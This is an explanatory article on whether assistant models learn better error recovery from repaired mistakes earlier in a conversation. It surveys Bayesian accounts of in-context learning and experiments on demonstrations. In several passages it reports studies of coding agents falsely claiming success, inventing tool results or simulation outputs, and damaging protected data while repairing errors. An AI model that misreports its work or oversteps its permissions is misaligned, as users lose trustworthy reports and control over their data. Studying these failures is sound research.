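# In-context learning of recovery behavior after failure in assistant models

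## What is a recovery, and what can a model learn within one conversation?

An assistant model is a language model trained to answer requests, write code or operate software for a user. Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts how a text continues, into an assistant. Assistant models make mistakes, and they often repair a mistake within the same conversation, either unprompted or after the user points it out. The record of the repair then stays in the conversation as part of the model's input. In-context learning of recovery behavior is the effect this record may have on how the model handles later mistakes.

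In an invented example, a user asks a coding assistant to run a script on this month's sales file. The assistant gives the script a wrong path, which leads to an old copy. The script runs without an error message, and the assistant reports success. The user sees last month's totals and tells the assistant to admit the failure, check the path and run the script again. The assistant does so. Later in the same conversation, it uses another wrong path, which is the same type of error. After that, it calls a web service that times out, which is a different type of error.

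Real agents fail in much the same way. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent whose command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 and printed nothing. The agent took the lack of output to mean the command had worked, and built a whole website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) lists 12 types of error by agents that operate computers, including the two in the invented case: entering a wrong path, and reporting success while substantive requirements remain unmet.

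### Weights, context and memory

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. The weights don't change during a conversation, but the input grows. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the context window to a working memory, separate from the text on which the model trained. The window holds the instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies and the output of any tools, and each new reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. The model's history is the earlier turns that are still in its input.

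Anthropic's interface for developers keeps nothing between requests by default, according to *Using the Messages API*, so the developer's program sends the full conversation again each time. The coding assistant can take account of its repaired mistake only because each new request includes the text of the mistake and the repair. But when a conversation nears the limit of the window, software can replace the older turns with a summary, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns first.

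A new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones unless a memory feature carries text over. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window, then loads instruction files the user wrote and notes the model wrote for itself, some based on the user's corrections. Anthropic recommends adding to the instruction file when the model makes the same mistake a second time. It also warns that the model treats these files as context and that nothing enforces them.

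OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024, when users could first ask it to save a detail for future chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added in April 2025, that draws on past chats, and a stronger version of it released in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature does not keep every detail of every conversation, so the lesson about the file path may or may not turn up in a chat next week. A user who wants to exclude it can open a temporary chat and choose the setting that ignores existing memories. Memory is separate from training, but a conversation can still affect the weights of a later model, since OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the account's setting allows it.

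### Learning from text in the input

In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by text in its current input, without any change to its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with in-weights learning, which happens during training. In the traditional set-up, the input contains a few worked examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to solve. An example of the desired behavior in the input is called a demonstration, and "one-shot" means there is exactly one. Researchers also use "in-context learning" more broadly, for instance when a model picks up an unfamiliar language from material in its input.

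Bigelow and colleagues, who give a formal account of how such evidence adds up, present their demonstrations as exchanges between a user and an assistant. A recovery in an ordinary conversation has the same form but is a much less tidy demonstration. The repaired path error adds at least three kinds of text to the history: an instruction (admit the failure, check, rerun), a fact (where the sales file is), and an example of an assistant doing as the user asked. Any of them could improve later behavior. If the assistant gets the second path right because the first repair revealed the name of the correct folder, it has learned a fact about the project and perhaps nothing about handling errors. If it checks the path because the user's instruction still seems to apply, it is following an instruction. If it truthfully reported a timeout, which the user never mentioned, that would be better evidence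 that something more general had carried over, provided that it would not have done so without the earlier repair.

### Error, recognition, recovery and task success

Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a faulty step and "failure" for the outcome of a whole run. In phrases such as "failure response", "failure" has its broader everyday meaning, which includes single errors. Zhao and colleagues studied 610 successful runs by coding agents built largely on models from 2025, and 71% of those runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered.

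A recovery is the resolution of a particular error, whether or not the whole task then succeeds. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in which agents browsed the web or used desktop programs. For each error, they marked the onset, any visible recognition, and any recovery. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed the airport code there at step 4. It recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site to resume the search at step 8.

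Agents that recognize an error do not always recover from it, and some recover without visibly recognizing it. Of the 725 errors that agents resolved in this collection, 172 had no identifiable moment when the agent noticed anything wrong. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs, then picks the right product without ever diagnosing the loop.

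Recovering from an error is different from completing the task. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, saved the state of agents' runs just after an error and let 12 models resume from the same points. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place. A run could count as a success with a duplicate payment still in place, for example. In simulated telecom and banking tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors with the help of a repair plan but did not achieve what the user wanted in any of those runs. Recovery and task success are still related. Duan and colleagues found that agents finished 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Harder tasks could lower both recovery and completion rates, so the gap does not measure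 what recovery by itself contributes.

In the invented case, the error is the wrong path. The model recognizes it only after the user's message. Recovery is complete once the script has run on the right file, and the task succeeds if the user then has correct totals.

### The parts of a failure response

A model's failure response is what it does after an error. It has four parts: correcting the error, reporting it truthfully, staying composed and keeping to the rules. A model can do well on one part and badly on another, so an earlier recovery may also affect them differently.

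A model can truthfully report an error without correcting it. Dokme and colleagues report the clearest example. When the model gpt-oss-20b was given a repair plan, it told the simulated user about the error in 61% of its telecom and banking runs but corrected none of the errors. For 15 of their 129 saved errors, Dokme and colleagues proved from the environment's own code that no available action could undo the damage, though an agent could still tell the user what happened.

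False reports are common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, from cases in which the agent backed down after a user challenged it, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. For example, one agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed.

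Whether the model receives a sign of the failure makes a large difference. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents gave a value that no tool had supplied, or a made-up excuse for not giving one, at rates that ranged from 10% to 25% across prompts. According to the paper, the main cause was failures that left no sign in the input, and agents that received notice of a failure reported it honestly. But models sometimes make false claims even when the failure is visible. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a visible tool failure, such as a browser timeout or a missing attachment, and 22.8% of the responses under ordinary instructions still claimed a success that had not occurred. These false claims clustered in certain prompts. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% where the prompt forced a choice and close to zero where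 the prompt was neutral.

The two later errors in the invented case therefore differ in whether they produce a warning, as well as in type. A timeout usually does, while a wrong path that leads to an old file does not. An assistant that reports the timeout honestly may not have learned to do so earlier in the conversation.

Composure concerns the wording and steadiness of the response. A composed assistant states the error and goes on working. One without composure may fill its replies with apologies, self-reproach or alarm, or abandon a sensible plan after a setback. The term describes output, whether or not the model feels anything. A calm reply can still be false. Dokme and colleagues score the other parts of the response but not composure.

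The rules are the limits that the user, the service's operator or the task imposes. An assistant would break them if it got the sales script to run by copying files into a folder it has no permission to change. Dokme and colleagues found that agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 25 AppWorld runs but damaged protected data in four of them.

### How a recovery enters the history

In a self-recovery, the model resolves the error through its own further reasoning and actions, as in the flight search. The user may also guide the recovery, as in the invented case, though real corrections tend to take more than one message. Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a false report, dealing with the problem took a median of three user turns and 19 tool calls. One recovery can therefore be a long stretch of text that includes several failed repairs.

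The third route is to paste in an example of a well-handled failure, which a user can copy from another conversation or make up. Developers can also present the example as the assistant's own writing, because Anthropic's interface accepts earlier assistant messages that the model didn't write. Similarly, Dokme and colleagues give one model the recorded history of another model's error and let it continue.

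A pasted example and a user's correction are both local fixes, which a user adds to improve the model's behavior in that conversation without changing its weights. They differ in what they leave in the context. When the model recovers, alone or under guidance, the failed attempt ordinarily stays in the context with the repair, so the model's next input contains both its false report of success and its later admission. A pasted example can show good conduct without including a failed attempt at the present task.

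The user can sometimes remove the failed attempt from the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Code has a rewind command that returns the conversation to an earlier message, with the option to keep the current code. Rewinding to a point before the mistake creates a clean context, which is an input that contains the task but none of the failed or misleading turns. It also removes the repair and anything the model might have learned from it.

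### Three questions about the example

A recovery from one failure may or may not carry over to the next. After the user's correction, the assistant may check the second path before it reports anything, but it may or may not take the same care with the timeout. An experiment could test this directly by inserting one recovery into randomly chosen conversations and comparing how the model handles later failures with and without it. No known study has done this. Duan and colleagues observed recoveries that agents happened to make, so an agent that recovers twice may just be a capable agent on an easy task. Much of the answer has to be inferred from experiments on related questions.

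It is unclear how long any effect of the correction lasts. The model might take a second wrong path two turns after the correction or two hundred, and by then a summary may have replaced the original exchange.

If the assistant behaves well for the rest of the conversation after a failure, the cause may be the text that the user added or the model's disposition, which is how it tends to behave across a range of contexts, given its weights.

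## How far should one example move a model, in theory?

One theory of in-context learning, the Bayesian account, treats it as a kind of statistical inference. During training, a model learns to continue texts from many sources, including careful engineers, careless ones and villains in novels. It can predict a new text better if it can tell what kind of source produced it, and the theory holds that it in effect infers this from the text. Researchers call the possible sources or patterns "latent concepts" because the text doesn't state them. On this account, each example in the input makes some concepts more probable and others less, and the model's next output reflects the updated probabilities.

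For the coding assistant that reported last month's totals, the concepts might be an assistant that checks its work and admits errors, and an assistant that does neither. On this account, the repaired path error makes carefulness more or less probable as a description of the assistant in this conversation, rather than teaching the model how to be careful. How far the error moves the model depends on how probable carefulness was beforehand.

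### Prior odds plus evidence

The odds of a concept are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the text by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is if the concept is true than if it is false. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log odds after the text = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

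The prior odds represent the model's tendency before it reads the examples, and the log likelihood ratio is the evidence in them. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Plotted against L, this probability forms an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Bigelow and colleagues extend the sum to any number of examples, N. They assume that a concept loses credit for every example that doesn't match it. If all N examples match the target concept, the alternative loses N units of credit and the target loses none, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But earlier experiments had found that models gain less from each further example, roughly following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−α), and arrive at this formula:

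log odds after N examples = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the evidence from the first example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the evidence from later examples shrinks. (One intermediate equation has the signs reversed, but the paper's definition of the odds and final model agree with the version here.) The target concept becomes more probable than its alternative when the sum passes zero, at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

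### A worked example

Nobody has measured b, γ or α for recovery, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose the first example provides evidence of 1, in natural logarithms, and the total evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, so that four examples provide 2 and nine provide 3. The table gives the probability that the assistant checks a path before reporting success, for three starting points.

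| Before any example | After 1 example | After 4 examples | After 9 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.997 |

A probability of 0.05 corresponds to log odds of −2.94. One example raises the log odds to −1.94, a probability of about 0.125, and the assistant needs nine examples to pass a probability of one half. An assistant that starts at a probability of 0.40 has log odds of −0.41, so one example raises its log odds to 0.59, a probability of about 0.64.

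The first example multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in every row, but it adds 24 percentage points to the middle row and only 7.5 and 3 points to the others. One example therefore changes the rate most when the behavior was neither rare nor nearly certain beforehand. An experimenter who tested a model that almost never or almost always admits errors could find little change after a recovery, even if the recovery had its full effect on the log odds.

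The number of examples needed depends heavily on the assumed values. If later examples counted as much as the first, the assistant that starts at 0.05 would need three examples instead of nine. If the first example carried evidence of 3, that assistant would need only one. With the square-root rule, an assistant that starts at 0.01 would need 22.

### What the formula has predicted

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on questions about personality. They showed a model between 0 and 128 questions with answers that fitted a persona, then asked it whether a given statement was something it would say. Three of the five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two held nihilistic views. They chose behaviors that the models could produce but rarely did, partly because post-training suppresses them.

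They also shifted the models' starting tendencies through activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity to make a behavior more or less likely. According to the formula, steering should change b but not the effect of the examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas, at steering strengths the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. For two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to reach the crossover point, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

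A second task used sentences from financial news with the sentiment labels switched, so that the model had to learn the new labels from the examples. The correlation was 0.96 on this task and 0.87 for traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. Llama-3.1-70B also followed the formula (correlation 0.98), but it needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, while the smaller models often needed more. If larger models generally learn from fewer examples, a single example of recovery might change a current assistant's behavior more than it would change that of the models in this study.

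Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, not numbers of examples, so they did not test whether a formula fitted to long prompts can predict the effect of one example. They fitted averages over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples, from which we can infer little about any single conversation. Every answer they measured was a choice between fixed labels. Recovery involves open-ended text and actions, and no one has tested whether the formula applies to it.

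### What a recovery is evidence of

In the persona experiments, every example matched the target, but a recovery episode also contains a failure. Under the rule that Bigelow and colleagues use to count evidence, a false report of success would count against the careful assistant and the later repair would count in its favor. If the two carried equal weight, they would cancel out. With two failed attempts before the repair, the net evidence would count against the careful assistant, and under the assumptions of the worked example, the assistant that starts at 0.40 would fall to about 0.27.

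This arithmetic is also an inference, and it probably treats the text too crudely. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only pairs of opposing concepts. A conversation could also point to a third kind of assistant, one that makes mistakes and corrects them when told to. The invented episode fits that description better than either of the others. A model that inferred this would be more likely to admit its next error when the user complained, but no more likely to check its work before then.

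The user's part in the repair also affects how strong the evidence is. A likelihood ratio depends on how surprising the text would be if the concept were false. Even a careless assistant would probably comply once the user had told it to admit the failure, check the path and run the script again, so its compliance is weak evidence about what it would do unprompted. Noticing the old totals by itself would be much more typical of a careful assistant, and so stronger evidence for one. On this reasoning, a self-recovery should increase later unprompted checking more than a guided recovery from the same error. The instruction in a guided recovery could make up the difference, but through a different mechanism.

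One repair also fits many rules. The model might learn to check this file, to check every path, to check everything before reporting, or to do what the user just said. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows how harmful such ambiguity can be. It gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, which leaves open whether the answer for the United States should be the capital or the largest city. Adding Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would make clear that the answer is the largest city, since neither is a capital.

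In one of their experiments, a model had to name a sport for each country. Some prompts paired countries with distinctive national sports, which made the rule clear, and others used sports that several rules could explain. Two Qwen models answered 56% and 60% of the test questions correctly with eight clear examples, but only 16% and 20% with eight ambiguous ones. In the invented case, a second example that repaired a different type of error would narrow down the rule more than one that repaired another wrong path.

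### Showing and telling

A user who corrects the assistant also tells it what to do. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compares task descriptions with examples on a common scale. It treats a description as a prior, meaning an expectation about where the answer lies before the model sees any examples. A description's specificity is how little it leaves open, and its reliability is the probability that it is about the right task.

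Effective sample size measures descriptions and demonstrations on a common scale. A description's effective sample size is the number of extra demonstrations needed to keep the predictor's average error the same when the description is removed. If two demonstrations plus a description predict as well as twelve demonstrations alone, the description has an effective sample size of ten.

Nguyen and colleagues first calculate how far one example should move an ideal predictor in linear regression. The predictor must learn five hidden weights that turn five input numbers into an output. Each demonstration gives one set of inputs and a slightly noisy output, while a description gives an estimate of all five weights. A precise estimate that is certain to be relevant is worth about 106 demonstrations, but the same estimate is worth only 4.7 if it has a 10% chance of being irrelevant.

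The drop is so large because, without demonstrations, the predictor has no evidence of whether the description applies. Its prediction has to allow for both possibilities, and the occasional irrelevant description causes large errors. The expected squared error is 50 with no description, 0.05 with the reliable one and about 9.5 with the unreliable one. Making the description ten times more precise raises its value from 5.9 demonstrations to 106 if it is reliable, but only from 4.1 to 4.7 if it is unreliable. Demonstrations can restore most of the lost value because they show whether the description applies. After 100 demonstrations, the unreliable description is worth another 83.5.

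The mechanism may carry over to the coding assistant, though the figures do not. "Check the path before you report" is a precise instruction for handling a second wrong path. Whether it applies to a timeout is uncertain, and adding more detail about paths would not change that. An instruction that covers tool failures in general would be more certain to apply, but less specific. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving demonstrations alongside any instruction that may be wrong, so that the model can check one against the other. A user who corrects an assistant and gets it to carry out the repair has in effect provided both an instruction and one demonstration.

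With so few demonstrations, the wording of the instruction should still have a strong influence. Under the assumptions of Tong and colleagues, the effect of an instruction fades exponentially as consistent examples accumulate, even if the instruction is wrong. They tested this on addition problems where they replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers. The wrong signs strongly influenced a large Qwen model at first, but less as the number of examples rose toward 50. When the wrong signs varied from one example to the next, their influence grew instead. A user who gives a different faulty instruction at each repair could therefore make the model more dependent on the wording, however many repairs the context contains.

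### How close language models come to the ideal

A real model may learn less from the evidence than an ideal predictor would. Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to predict the next number in a series scattered around an unknown average, a simpler task than regression. Some prompts included a sentence with a precise estimate of that average. The table gives the estimate's effective sample size for three of the models, first when the estimate was reliable and then when the prompt included a correct warning that it had a 10% chance of being wrong. Each figure is the median over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations.

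| Predictor | Reliable estimate | Estimate with 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 10 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 35 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 35 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 28 | 3.2 |

"Reasoning" here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Five models could run without reasoning, and in that mode they all got less than a third of the value that an ideal predictor would get from the reliable estimate. Four of the six models tested with reasoning predicted almost as accurately as the ideal predictor. When the estimate might be wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 relied on it less if the numbers contradicted it, but only with reasoning.

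Ordinary instructions rarely come with a stated probability of error, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested notes written in words. A model had to sort messages into two folders according to one of 60 possible rules. A specific note, such as one saying that a message must request a payment to go into folder A, left only two rules possible. After two sorted examples, the note was worth 11.4 further examples to the ideal predictor, 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. If the note had an even chance of being wrong, its value fell to 3.0 for the ideal predictor, 2.6 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.2 for GPT-6 Sol. Such notes are closer to a user's instructions, although the prompt still listed the kinds of rules that were possible and gave the odds that the note was wrong.

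Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar gap. In one of their tasks, a model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments, given the exact probability of each result. Without reasoning, recent models often ranked the right protein as most likely but gave it too high or too low a probability. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answer. When the probabilities were too complicated to work out by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run, and it matched the exact answer only when it could run code.

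These results show that models can do the calculation when a prompt sets it out. But the Bayesian account of in-context learning claims that examples shift a model's behavior as if it had done such a calculation, whether or not it writes anything down. A user who corrects a coding assistant doesn't state the odds that the assistant is careful or ask it to update them. An assistant that reasons before it acts might reread the repair and apply the lesson deliberately, but neither study tested that.

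### Where the account breaks down

In the original mathematical result, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that an ideal predictor trained on a certain type of artificial text would learn in context by implicit Bayesian inference, provided the concepts underlying the text were distinct enough. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, this does not prove that ordinary prompts work the same way.

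Real models also respond to the order of their examples, which an exact Bayesian predictor would ignore if the examples were interchangeable, like a series of coin flips. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models depend on order but argue that their predictions can still be close to the Bayesian ones. In a number-prediction task, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.39 bits from the ideal after 25 examples and 0.13 bits after 100. These results support using the Bayesian approximation more for long prompts than for a single example.

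In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. A coherent Bayesian predictor would not expect its own answers to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, since they contain no new information about the question. But the model's average answer drifted over roughly the first five repetitions before it settled. A self-recovery is also text that the model wrote itself, and one recovery falls within that unstable early stretch, although repeating an answer is much simpler than repairing an error.

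An example's position can matter as much as its content. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve demonstrations left the average result unchanged but shifted the results for half of the individual prompts by more than 1 nat (the unit of evidence in natural logarithms), the amount the worked example above assumed for a whole demonstration. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, favored the later examples. *Order Matters* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that order alone could change the accuracy of GPT-3, a much older model, by tens of percentage points.

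Order matters in a conversation. An assistant that failed and then recovered has a better record than one that recovered and then failed again, but the formula of Bigelow and colleagues would give both the same score because it counts matching and mismatching examples without regard to sequence. A bias toward recent text would help the user right after the repair, since the repair is more recent than the failure, but this advantage could shrink as other work fills the conversation.

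Copying can also look like learning. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, rearranged the examples in 69 problems where at least one example had the same answer as the test question. Putting such an example last raised accuracy by up to 71 percentage points. A model could gain that much by repeating the latest answer, without understanding the medicine any better. The coding assistant could also copy the folder name from the repair, which is one reason the timeout is a better test than a second wrong path. A model can also copy failed text from the history.

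## Does one correct example reliably help in practice?

The Bayesian account predicts that one matching example raises the odds of the behavior it shows. Researchers have tested simpler versions of this prediction by changing the examples in a prompt and scoring the model's next answer. They mostly used short classification and reasoning problems, not recoveries from failure, and usually gave the model several examples instead of one.

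### One example, different labels

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The datasets were MNLI (general text), QNLI (questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia) and SciTail (school science). Prompts contained 0 to 15 examples, and the paper repeated each test with ten random draws. The score, macro-F1, is given here on a scale of 0 to 100. It averages a model's performance over the possible labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

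Llama-3.1-8B did best with a single example on all three datasets. Its score rose from 77.1 to 82.2 on QNLI, from 63.4 to 68.6 on MNLI and from 78.2 to 86.5 on SciTail. The other models usually did best with between 2 and 15 examples. No model did best without examples, but Mistral-7B gained almost nothing on two datasets (84.0 to 84.1 and 72.5 to 72.8). These figures probably overstate the benefit of examples a little, because each model's best prompt was chosen using the same questions that produced the reported scores.

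Testing a model with only one example can be misleading. On MNLI, a single example made Phi-4-mini give the same answer to nearly every question, and the problem persisted with up to five examples. With 15, it scored 80.6, compared with 50.8 with none.

In seven of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the score also differed significantly depending on whether the example's label was "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) or something else. Entailment examples usually worked best, and Dikaios and colleagues do not know why. Part of the effect was a shift in how often the model gave each answer. Without an example, 26% of Llama-3.2-3B's MNLI answers would have had to change to match the true proportions of the three labels. After one example labeled "neutral", 61% would have had to change.

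A guided recovery also has something like a label, since it ends with the assistant admitting a failure. It could lead the assistant to admit failure more often later without making it any better at telling failed work from successful work. In an experiment with only failed tasks, this would look like an improvement. To detect the problem, the experimenter would also have to include successful tasks and count how often the assistant reported a failure that had not happened.

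### When correct examples lower accuracy

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the inputs of examples while keeping every answer correct. In their main experiment, models saw 32 examples and then labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers edited the example sentences to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For instance, a statement that a film is wonderful became a statement that the writer can't call it wonderful. As a control, they replaced the example sentences with neutral facts unrelated to films. The table gives the percentage of unedited test sentences that each model labeled correctly.

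| Model | No examples | Original examples | All examples edited | All examples irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The smaller models did worse with correct but edited examples than with no examples or with irrelevant ones, so losing track of the task can't be the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model infers more than the task from its examples, including what kind of input to expect and which features matter. If most of the examples contain a phrase that reverses the sentiment, the model may also reverse the sentiment of sentences without such a phrase.

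The same examples often helped when the models were tested on edited sentences. Qwen2.5-32B labeled 79.1% of these sentences correctly without examples and 99.2% after 32 edited examples, but only 37.3% after 32 original ones, even though the original examples look harmless. Matching the examples to the test sentences did not help every model. Gemma-4 2B labeled 46.1% of the edited sentences correctly after original examples and 28.8% after edited ones.

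Large models were almost unaffected in the film-review task but not in a harder one. On difficult logic problems, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.7% when all eight examples contained distracting facts, still far above the 58.3% it achieved without examples. Examples with distracting facts can therefore still help, though less than cleaner ones.

In the invented case, the repaired path error is a correct example, and it is more like a second wrong path than like a timeout. The experiments on edited sentences suggest that the repair could help the assistant with the second path but not with the timeout, and could even make it handle the timeout worse. They can't show how large such an effect would be. Qiu and colleagues used 8 to 32 examples, and editing a quarter of the film-review examples did little damage (Llama-2-7B still scored 98.5%). A single recovery has no other examples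 to weaken its effect, but it also provides much less evidence than 32 edited sentences.

### Worked reasoning and models that already reason

A recovery is more like a worked solution than a labeled sentence, because it contains a diagnosis, some steps and a result. Worked solutions helped earlier language models so consistently that researchers routinely included them in tests. But worked solutions can hurt reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

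In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar solved problem from a large collection. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and by 1–5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With three examples, the losses reached 35% and 8%. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the drop.

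Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the model copies steps from an example that only superficially resembles the test question. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18 to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The model reused that step in a question about divisibility by 22, where it did not apply. The second cause is that the model fails to transfer the example's method to a new problem. One example solved a seating problem by listing every forbidden pair of neighbors. The test question ruled out choosing a chair along with both of its neighbors, so the model should have listed forbidden groups of three. Instead, it applied the example's rule that no two neighbors could be chosen.

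The coding assistant could make the first mistake when the web service times out. The user again lacks correct totals, and the most recent repair in the conversation was to check a path and rerun the script. An assistant that copied those steps would look for an error in a path that was correct.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose having the model extract the lesson from the example before solving the new problem. The model first notes how the example differs from the new question, then works out which parts of the method should carry over. Finally, it solves the question with only those notes in view, so it can't copy the original solution. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 for this method, a version that adds rounds of self-correction, and a baseline that takes the model's most common answer from three attempts.

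| Model | No example | Three answers and a vote | Lesson extracted | Lesson plus self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.7 |

Much of the improvement could come from the extra computation. Voting, which used no examples, came within three points of the basic method, and a vote over 32 answers slightly beat the version with self-correction on all three models. The basic method's gains on GPQA were smaller, at 0.1 to 2 points. Still, the procedure turned a loss into a gain. In a simpler variant, the model reasoned with the example in view and then answered without it. This recovered only some of the accuracy lost by adding the example, which suggests that the example had already distorted the reasoning.

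A user could imitate the first part of this method by asking the assistant, after a repair, to state in general terms what went wrong and when the same check would apply. The full method also removes the original solution, which stays in an ordinary conversation.

### A wrong answer beside the right one

The examples so far contained only correct answers, whereas a recovery shows a mistake followed by its correction. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) ran the experiment closest to that format, using 17 text classification datasets and four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They expected a model to learn from seeing its own errors corrected.

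The researchers first had the model label a test text after seeing eight labeled examples. The model then labeled each of the eight examples, using the other seven as a guide. Finally, the researchers showed it all eight texts, each with the model's predicted label and the correct label, followed by the test text and its first prediction for that text, and asked it for the test text's correct label. They varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong and compared the results with ordinary prompts containing the same texts and only the correct labels.

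The corrections did not help overall. When all eight predictions were correct, the two methods performed equally well. When two or more were wrong, the corrective prompts did significantly worse across the datasets, and the gap widened with each further correction. The table gives macro-F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B on customer reviews, which have two labels, and on DBpedia, a topic dataset with 14 labels.

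| Wrong predictions among the eight | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, corrective | DBpedia, ordinary | DBpedia, corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| 6 | 91.1 | 55.7 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| 8 | 91.1 | 8.0 | 78.8 | 12.8 |

The models seem to have learned that the correct label differs from the predicted one, as it does in every example in the last row. A model following this rule would reverse all its first answers, including the correct ones, so its new score would be roughly 100 minus its old one. On film reviews, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.2 with ordinary prompts and 9.8 with eight corrections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models and disrupted their understanding of the task, but confusion can't fully explain a score of 8.0 on a task with two balanced labels,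 because guessing would score far higher.

This reading also fits the exception, DBpedia. It has 14 labels, so a model that changes its answer still has to use the text to choose a new one. When four or six of the eight predictions are wrong, neither "keep the label" nor "change the label" fits every example. In those conditions, the corrections improved Llama-3.1-8B by 4 to 5 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 3 to 7.

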